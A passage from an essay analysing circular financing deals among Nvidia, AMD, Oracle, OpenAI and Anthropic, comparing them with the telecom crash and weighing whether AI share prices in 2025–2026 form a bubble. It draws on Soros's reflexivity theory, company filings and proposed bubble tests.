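The two share-price reactions also had different causes. An investment gives Nvidia a share of OpenAI's success, whereas a guarantee mostly exposes it to OpenAI's failure. The 4.5% fall was measured during one morning, when Nvidia also announced an investment in another AI company, Safe Superintelligence. Nvidia's shares were near a record high on the day it signed the $105 billion guarantee, although its previous guarantees of partners' leases had totalled at most $3.5 billion. Investors objected to the size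 of one deal but continued to accept far more of this kind of risk than a year earlier.

### AMD's warrant

AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, used its own shares to win OpenAI as a customer. Under the agreement that the company filed in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI plans to buy six gigawatts of AMD chips but has bound itself to only the first. In return, AMD gave it a warrant to buy 160 million shares for one cent each, or $1.6 million in all. The shares vest, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to them, in stages:

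- The first batch vests after AMD delivers one gigawatt of its MI450 chips.
- Later batches vest as purchases rise to six gigawatts.
- AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of them $600.
- OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can take up any vested shares.

The warrant expires in October 2030. AMD redacted the detailed schedule in its filing, so outsiders don't know how many shares vest at each stage.

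AMD's shares rose about 29% to $213 on 6 October 2025, when AMD and OpenAI announced their deal, adding $78 billion to AMD's market value. *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*, by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2025), jokes about this by imagining a negotiation in which AMD quotes a price of $78 billion for the chips, the same amount that the announcement was about to add to its value. OpenAI could then pay for the chips partly with the rise in AMD's shares that its own order had caused.

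At $213 a share, the full warrant would be worth $34 billion, or 44% of Levine's $78 billion bill. AMD's existing shareholders could still gain. Even if investors had overlooked the 160 million new shares, dividing the same market value among all the shares, old and new, would give a price of about $194, 18% more than before the deal.

| Date | AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares |
|---|---|---|
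| 3 October 2025, before the deal | $164.67 | $26 billion |
| 6 October 2025, midday | $213 | $34 billion |
| Early October 2026 | above $600 | above $96 billion |
| Early November 2026 | about $540 | about $86 billion |
| 23 November 2026 | $453.46 | $73 billion |

The terms of OpenAI's deal with AMD create a reflexive loop. OpenAI's orders can raise AMD's share price, a higher price unlocks more shares for OpenAI, and OpenAI can sell those shares to pay for more chips. The loop can also run in reverse. If AMD's share price falls and stays below the deal's targets, OpenAI gets fewer shares to help pay for chips and has less reason to order beyond the first gigawatt.

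But more than a year after Levine's column, the rise in AMD's shares had not yet paid for any of OpenAI's chips. No shares vest until AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, so OpenAI has to pay for that gigawatt by other means. AMD's shares had passed $600 by early October 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but the price target is only one of the conditions. In late November, AMD did not expect the warrant to become exercisable within 60 days and had not reported that any shares had vested, according to Scott (2026) in *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion*.

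In November AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that OpenAI was among the customers running their first racks of AMD's new chips, and the company's data-centre revenue had risen 97% in a year to $8.5 billion, as Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. AMD also recorded a $1.1 billion charge for OpenAI's warrant and an identical one it gave Meta in February 2026. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, explains that the charge doesn't use any cash and grows when AMD's shares rise. If both customers earned all their shares, they would together own about 16% of AMD.

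AMD's higher share price has already affected its business in another way, by letting it make an acquisition with fewer shares, as Soros described conglomerates doing. In November AMD registered about 15 million shares for the sellers of World Labs, an AI company it was buying. The shares were worth $6.7 billion at the filing's price of $446.78 each. At AMD's share price before the OpenAI deal, the purchase would have taken about 41 million shares.

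### Oracle's $300 billion contract

On 10 September 2025 Oracle's shares rose 36%, their largest one-day gain since 1992, after the company reported $455 billion of contracted future revenue. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. That is about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue in its previous financial year.

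Oracle's contract with OpenAI is circular only as part of a longer chain, because Oracle was not funding OpenAI. Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing power, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. Each company can report growth as the same money passes through it, although Oracle must build the data centres before OpenAI pays to use them.

Oracle borrowed to fund the expansion, starting with an $18 billion bond sale later that September. Lenders probably cared more about the OpenAI contract than about Oracle's share price, because revenue from the contract could repay them. The share price became important in 2026, when Oracle planned to raise part of its funding by selling shares. By then the shares had lost all of their September gain, so the expansion diluted existing shareholders more than it would have at the September price.

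The contract is still in place, and in August 2026 Hong still listed Oracle among OpenAI's partners for computing capacity. Most of the payments are due from 2027 onwards, so neither the jump in September 2025 nor the later fall reflected money that OpenAI had paid.

### Cloud companies' stakes in AI developers

The largest cloud companies also own parts of the AI developers that rent their computers. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In July 2026 AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of chips and invest up to $5 billion in it (Lilly, 2026, *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip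 Deal*).

Because of these stakes, a rise in one company's valuation can raise another's reported profit. When new investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon, an early investor, has to record a gain on the shares it already owns. In the third quarter of 2025, such gains added $9.5 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit but brought in no cash. Its net income that quarter was $21.2 billion. An investor who valued Amazon on its net income would be counting enthusiasm for AI as earnings, though Amazon reports the gain separately and excludes it from operating profit.

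### Lucent, Nortel and Cisco

Just before the telecom crash, Cisco and Nortel had each given their customers financing worth more than 10% of annual revenue, according to Kahn, and the five largest equipment makers had provided financing equal to 123% of their combined earnings. Lucent had promised about $8 billion of credit by 2000, roughly a quarter of its annual sales, although customers had not drawn all of it. When the customers went bankrupt, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the future orders. Their networking businesses lost more than 90% of their value over the following decade.

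Nvidia's support for OpenAI is at least as large relative to sales. In late 2025 Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $57.0 billion, or $228 billion a year at that pace. Its $30 billion of OpenAI shares equals 13% of that annual figure, and the Ohio guarantee equals 46%. Nvidia's sales have grown since, and it may never have to pay anything on the guarantee.

Nvidia can bear a loss much better than Lucent could. It earned $31.9 billion in that quarter, enough to cover the whole OpenAI share purchase. Selling shares is also safer for OpenAI than borrowing, since it can't default on shares. AMD's warrant puts no cash at risk. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would suffer mainly from lost sales, but the danger would be far greater for Oracle and SB Energy, which have to borrow and build before they get paid.

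Defenders of the deals say suppliers often help to finance customers when capacity is scarce. Huang argues that AI developers' demand is growing faster than their credit histories, and that sites with land and power are now in short supply. This is a reasonable case for the Ohio guarantee, which secures such a site for Nvidia's chips. It explains AMD's warrants less well, because a company that could sell every chip at full price would not need to give its customers shares, as AMD did to win business from Nvidia. Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research, quoted by Colliander, thinks the incentives contributed to some sales but that customers' desire for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

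The defenders also say, correctly, that a circular deal is sound if outside customers pay in the end. The same was true for the telecom companies. Lucent's loans would have been good business if enough people had paid to use the networks before the debts came due. In the example, Nvidia's $10 billion covers at most a fifth of the cost of a gigawatt. Lenders and other investors can advance the rest, but the money to repay them has to come from people and businesses that pay to use AI.

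## Share prices, expected AGI and the warnings of a bubble

Many AI investors are paying for more than today's products because they expect AGI. In *Busting the myth of efficient markets*, published in November 2025, Byron Gilliam, who writes a newsletter for the crypto news company Blockworks, applies Soros's theory to that expectation. He argues that people who think AGI will happen invest in OpenAI, Nvidia and data centres, that their money makes AGI more likely, and that this attracts more investors.

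Gilliam's illustration is Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase. People had bet on which words Armstrong would say during an earnings call, and at the end of the call he read out the ones he had missed. Armstrong could make those bets come true just by talking. Nobody can do that with AGI, so the argument needs several premises:

1. Belief in AGI raises investment in AI.
2. The investment makes AI more capable.
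3. More capable AI brings in more revenue.
4. Enough of that revenue reaches the investors who paid.

If the first two are true, belief makes AGI likelier, though perhaps only slightly. Investors need all four to make money.

### From belief to better AI

Investors clearly funded the early research on belief, because the researchers had nothing to sell. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* reports that the London start-up DeepMind raised $2.3 million in 2010 from Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, for nearly half the company. DeepMind had no plans for a product. Google later bought it for $650 million and was soon spending $260 million a year on its staff. OpenAI's first backers wanted to stop Google from reaching AGI first.

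By 2026 it was harder to separate investors' belief in AGI from their belief in a growing business. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May and sold shares to the public in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), or $93.5 billion including the extra shares sold to the banks running it (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. Anthropic's new shareholders were therefore betting partly on something close to AGI, but they had also seen the company's revenue grow about fourteenfold in a year.

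OpenAI has similar ambitions but is finding it harder to raise money. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December, even after reducing the amount and its target valuation, and that its revenue growth had stagnated. Investors no longer seem to be satisfied with belief in AGI alone.

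AI has become more capable. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) reported in November that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. AGI would also have to do work outside software that is hard to check.

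It is less clear how much of this progress investors' money paid for. Training and running models takes chips, and spending on data centres has risen steeply. But by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion, so most of the money investors gave it had not yet gone into research. Cloud companies had built the data centres it rented, and its customers' payments covered its running costs in the first half of 2026. The unspent cash still helps, because suppliers are more willing to sign long contracts with a company that can pay.

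AI progress also speeds up further progress independently of share prices. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, attributes the rapid pace of progress largely to advanced models helping to build their successors. A fall in share prices would slow this process only if it left developers short of computing power.

### Revenue and who keeps it

Anthropic's accounts support the third premise. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The operating loss fell to $693 million. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, because notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The same enthusiasm that raised Amazon's reported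 profit thus produced one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, and neither figure is a good measure of the business.

Revenue relative to computing costs is a better guide. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for every $1 it spent on computing in late 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08. The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Growth slowed in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz.

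OpenAI's revenue shows that better models do not guarantee growth. The company publishes no full accounts, so most of its revenue figures are leaked run rates, which extend a short period's revenue to a full year. OpenAI also adds projected customer usage to its run rates, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

| Date | OpenAI's run rate |
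|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $20 billion |
| August 2026 | more than $40 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion |
| End of 2026, as OpenAI expected in October | $70 billion |

The August figure comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), and the forecast from Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal blamed the stall partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. The stall has lasted only two months, and OpenAI says its advertising business is growing quickly. But the company lost $13.5 billion on its operations in one quarter and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. It has about $130 billion left, enough for roughly three years at that rate.

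The fourth premise is the weakest, because customers can switch to a rival or to a model that costs far less. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot charge much for access. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. A company that spends heavily on a better model may therefore have only a few months to charge extra for it.

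So far, many customers have paid for the newest model anyway. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, rose from minus 13% to 19% between the first and second quarters of 2026, despite the competition. To keep that margin, Anthropic has to stay ahead of its competitors with each new model.

Suppliers also get paid first. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in second-quarter revenue on computing. Tully reports that it has signed about $630 billion of computing contracts and cannot cancel 70% of them by value. Even if prices fall, Anthropic will still owe that portion, about $441 billion, which equals nine and a half years of revenue at the second-quarter pace.

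Early investors have done best. The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each had a stake worth $25 billion after Anthropic's first week of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Investors who bought in November 2026 paid a price that already assumed great success.

### Being right about AGI and wrong about the price

Gilliam's loop could be a self-fulfilling prophecy and still end in a bust. Even if AGI arrives, investors could be wrong about when it will arrive, how profitable it will be or which companies will earn the profits. Gilliam accepts this and warns that in a bubble, investors push up prices faster than higher prices can improve the fundamentals.

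Suppose a company has $10 billion of revenue and investors value it at $1 trillion. Its technology succeeds and its revenue grows tenfold in five years, to $100 billion, as they expected. The company's value still depends on its profit margin and on the multiple of earnings that investors will then pay.

| Outcome after five years | Profit margin | Earnings | Multiple | Company's value | Investors' gain or loss |
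|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What investors expected | 40% | $40 billion | 40 | $1.6 trillion | +60% |
| Competition halves the margin | 20% | $20 billion | 40 | $800 billion | −20% |
| Investors also expect slower growth | 20% | $20 billion | 25 | $500 billion | −50% |

In the last case, the investors were right about the technology but lost half their money. Someone who had paid $300 billion for the same company would have gained 67%. Delay also reduces the annual return. If the expected outcome took ten years, a 60% gain would amount to less than 5% a year, and the company might have to sell new shares in the meantime, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of it.

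The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic, whose public offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion. At 25 times earnings, that valuation requires $60 billion of annual profit, or $300 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. That is about six and a half times its second-quarter pace. Anthropic could get there after growing fourteenfold in a year, but its shares would then be worth only what investors paid, leaving them no return for the risk. On 4 December the shares were 45% above the offering price, so buyers that day needed still more growth.

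| Company | Value | Revenue, at a yearly pace | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $1.5 trillion (November 2026) | $46 billion (second quarter of 2026) | 32 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (latest funding) | about $50 billion (November 2026) | 25 |
| Nvidia | around $5 trillion (July 2026) | $326 billion (quarter to April 2026) | 15 |

OpenAI's valuation, at which it was struggling to raise money, comes from 박 (2026), *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. 박 also reports that OpenAI now has less revenue than Anthropic. Anthropic's ratio in November was therefore somewhat below the 32 in the table, which uses older revenue.

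### Prices in 2000 and now

Cisco, the leading supplier of internet equipment, is the best-known case of investors who were right about a technology but paid too much. It was worth about $555 billion at its peak in March 2000, roughly 200 times its earnings that year. The internet grew as predicted, and Cisco's annual revenue tripled from $19 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2025, but its shares did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

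| | Peak of the dot-com boom | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 price, relative to the next year's expected earnings | about 25 times | about 23 times |
| S&P 500 price, relative to ten-year average earnings | about 44 times | above 40 times |
| Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | about 18% | about 30% |
| Leading equipment supplier's price, relative to earnings | Cisco, about 200 times | Nvidia, about 39 times |

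Nvidia looks much cheaper than Cisco did. In 2026 it also became cheaper relative to its earnings, because its sales grew while its market value stayed around $5 trillion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites Nvidia revenue of $81.6 billion for the quarter to April. If Nvidia kept the profit margin it had in late 2025, its shares cost about 27 times earnings in July.

But a low multiple is reassuring only if the earnings last, and Nvidia's earnings come mostly from other companies' capital spending. If Nvidia's earnings halved, a multiple of 27 would become 54 at the same share price. Accounting rules also raise the profits of the whole index while spending grows. Suppose a cloud company buys $60 billion of chips. Nvidia, at its late-2025 margin, reports about $34 billion of profit immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over six years and deducts $10 billion in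 the first. Together they report $24 billion more profit that year, even if nobody has paid to use the chips. The buyer deducts the other $50 billion over the next five years, and new purchases have to keep growing to offset those deductions.

The index also depends more on a few companies than it did in 2000, so a fall in AI shares would hurt people who never chose to invest in AI. Those companies have profitable older businesses, though, which makes a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash less likely.

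Comparing a company's market value with national income can mislead. When Nvidia's market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, journalists pointed out that this was more than the gross domestic product (GDP) of any country except the United States and China. But market value is an amount at one moment (a stock, in economic terms), while GDP is an amount produced over a year (a flow). The comparison is like saying that a $400,000 house is bigger than its owner's $80,000 salary. Revenue is also a flow, and Nvidia's annual rate in late 2025 was less than 1% of American GDP.

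The ratio of the total value of American shares to GDP has the same flaw, but it can still show whether shares are expensive by past standards. It can also rise for harmless reasons, though, such as companies earning more abroad. Comparing one flow with another is safer. For example, the Wall Street Journal estimated in September 2026 that AI investment had reached 3.6% of American GDP, against 1.1% for the internet build-out of 1996 to 2003.

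### The warnings and the replies

Some of the first warnings came from people who were building AI. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that investors were overexcited, as in the dot-com boom, when smart people got carried away by a kernel of truth. His description is close to Soros's combination of a real trend and a misconception. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said that AI was in an "industrial bubble", in which investors fund both good and bad ideas because they cannot tell them apart. He expected society to benefit anyway, as it did from the drugs that survived the biotech bubble of the 1990s.

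On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall sharply if investors became less hopeful about AI. It was worried about stretched valuations and the market's concentration in a few companies. OpenAI's value had more than tripled in a year, to $500 billion. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared share prices with those of the dot-com boom and said a fall could slow world growth and hit poorer countries hard.

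A year later, on 20 October 2026, Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said investors were "almost certainly" in an AI bubble. His reason was that American companies had been "very uneven" in getting value from AI, according to TechSpot's *Citadel's Ken Griffin says investors are "almost certainly" in an AI bubble* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin warns AI is ‘almost certainly’ in a bubble* adds that businesses were looking harder at what they paid OpenAI and Anthropic. In January Griffin had called AI garbage, but by May he was depressed by how much it could do, so he no longer doubted the technology when he gave his October warning. He thinks bubbles usually accompany great technological changes, and wishes he had kept his Amazon shares through the dot-com crash.

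Jensen Huang told investors in November 2025 that Nvidia saw "something very different" from a bubble. He said companies were moving ordinary computing from older processors to Nvidia's chips, adding AI to existing products and building new products around it. The move to Nvidia's chips would continue even if AGI never came. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs argued that profit growth explained the rise in large AI companies' shares. Analysts at Morgan Stanley pointed out that big American companies had about three times the cash flow and reserves of earlier bubble periods.

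These replies work against the claim that AI companies resemble the dot-coms that had almost no revenue. They are weaker against Soros's argument, because he expects earnings to rise during a boom as high share prices and easy credit help create them. Customers who pay for AI out of their own budgets are better evidence against his argument, and Anthropic's growth shows there are many of them.

The investor Howard Marks gave a different reply on 18 October 2026, reported in 澎湃新闻's *三位华尔街大佬激辩AI泡沫* (2026). He argued that a true bubble requires investors to be oblivious to risk, and that they were not oblivious while everybody was asking whether there was a bubble. On this view, warnings of a bubble help prevent one by making investors careful. The dot-com boom is a counterexample. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December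 1996, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index nearly quadrupled before it crashed in 2000. In Soros's twilight period, too, people have seen the risk and keep buying.

The same example shows why a warning is hard to act on. An investor who sold when Greenspan spoke in December 1996 missed more than three years of gains, and the Nasdaq's 2002 low was only slightly below its level that month.

### DeepSeek and the testing stage

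In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that its chatbot could match models that had cost far more to develop. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, removing about $600 billion from its market value. They rose 8.8% the next day but were still about 10% below their price before the fall. By June they had recovered fully, and by October Nvidia was worth $5 trillion.

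In hindsight, this fits the testing stage of Soros's model, since the boom survived and grew stronger. On the day, investors could draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers needed fewer for each model, but more if cheaper models led people to use AI much more.

Within two weeks, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet confirmed or raised their spending plans, which showed investors that DeepSeek had not stopped the boom at once. Investors still could not be sure the boom had survived, because spending can keep rising after a boom has turned. Cisco's quarterly sales, for example, grew for most of a year after its shares peaked in March 2000, then fell by about 30% in a single quarter.

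The model also does not define which setback counts as the test. South Korea's main share index fell 44% in 40 days in June and July 2026, as investors sold the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix. By 20 November the S&P 500 was 10% below its record. On 4 December Nvidia fell 8% and CoreWeave 12%, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue and a Senate hearing at which Huang testified. Setbacks still shook AI investors in late 2026, so the boom either had not reached Soros's conviction stage or had already passed it and was reversing.

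### Proposed tests for a bubble

Economists have tried to replace this kind of judgement with measurement. Wang and Chen start by dividing a price into the value of the cash a company will earn and a bubble, which people pay for only because they expect to sell at a higher price. The bubble earns no cash, so it has to keep growing to be worth holding. Suppose investors require a return of 8% a year and see a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst and leave nothing. It then has to grow by 35% in every year it survives, since 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08. Investors who know they are in a bubble can therefore have a sensible reason to stay invested.

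Wang and Chen propose several tests:

- Compare a share's price with an estimate of what the company's future cash is worth.
- Check whether prices are growing explosively, with each rise tending to produce a larger one.
- Look for growth that is faster than exponential and interrupted by ever quicker swings, which some physicists regard as a sign of a coming crash.
- Measure how excited investors are, and how many new shares companies are selling.
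- Work out whether spending on data centres will pay for itself.

Wang and Chen report no results from these tests. They conclude from published figures for revenue, spending and valuations that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the most danger in highly valued private AI developers, barely profitable app makers and speculative data centres, and the least in the large publicly traded suppliers.

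The first test is the closest to what investors want to know, but its result depends almost entirely on the forecast. In the example of the company worth $1 trillion, an analyst who expects a 40% margin would call the shares cheap, while one who expects 20% would call them expensive. The tests of price growth do not require forecasts, but they cannot distinguish a bubble from a business whose prospects are improving unusually fast.

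In November 2026, researchers at London Business School and Cambridge University put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at roughly 97%. They used language models to analyse about 486,000 market-related articles published in The Economist since 1843. But their method predicted crashes poorly. On average, it implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months of a reported bubble, while crashes followed 5.7% of the time.
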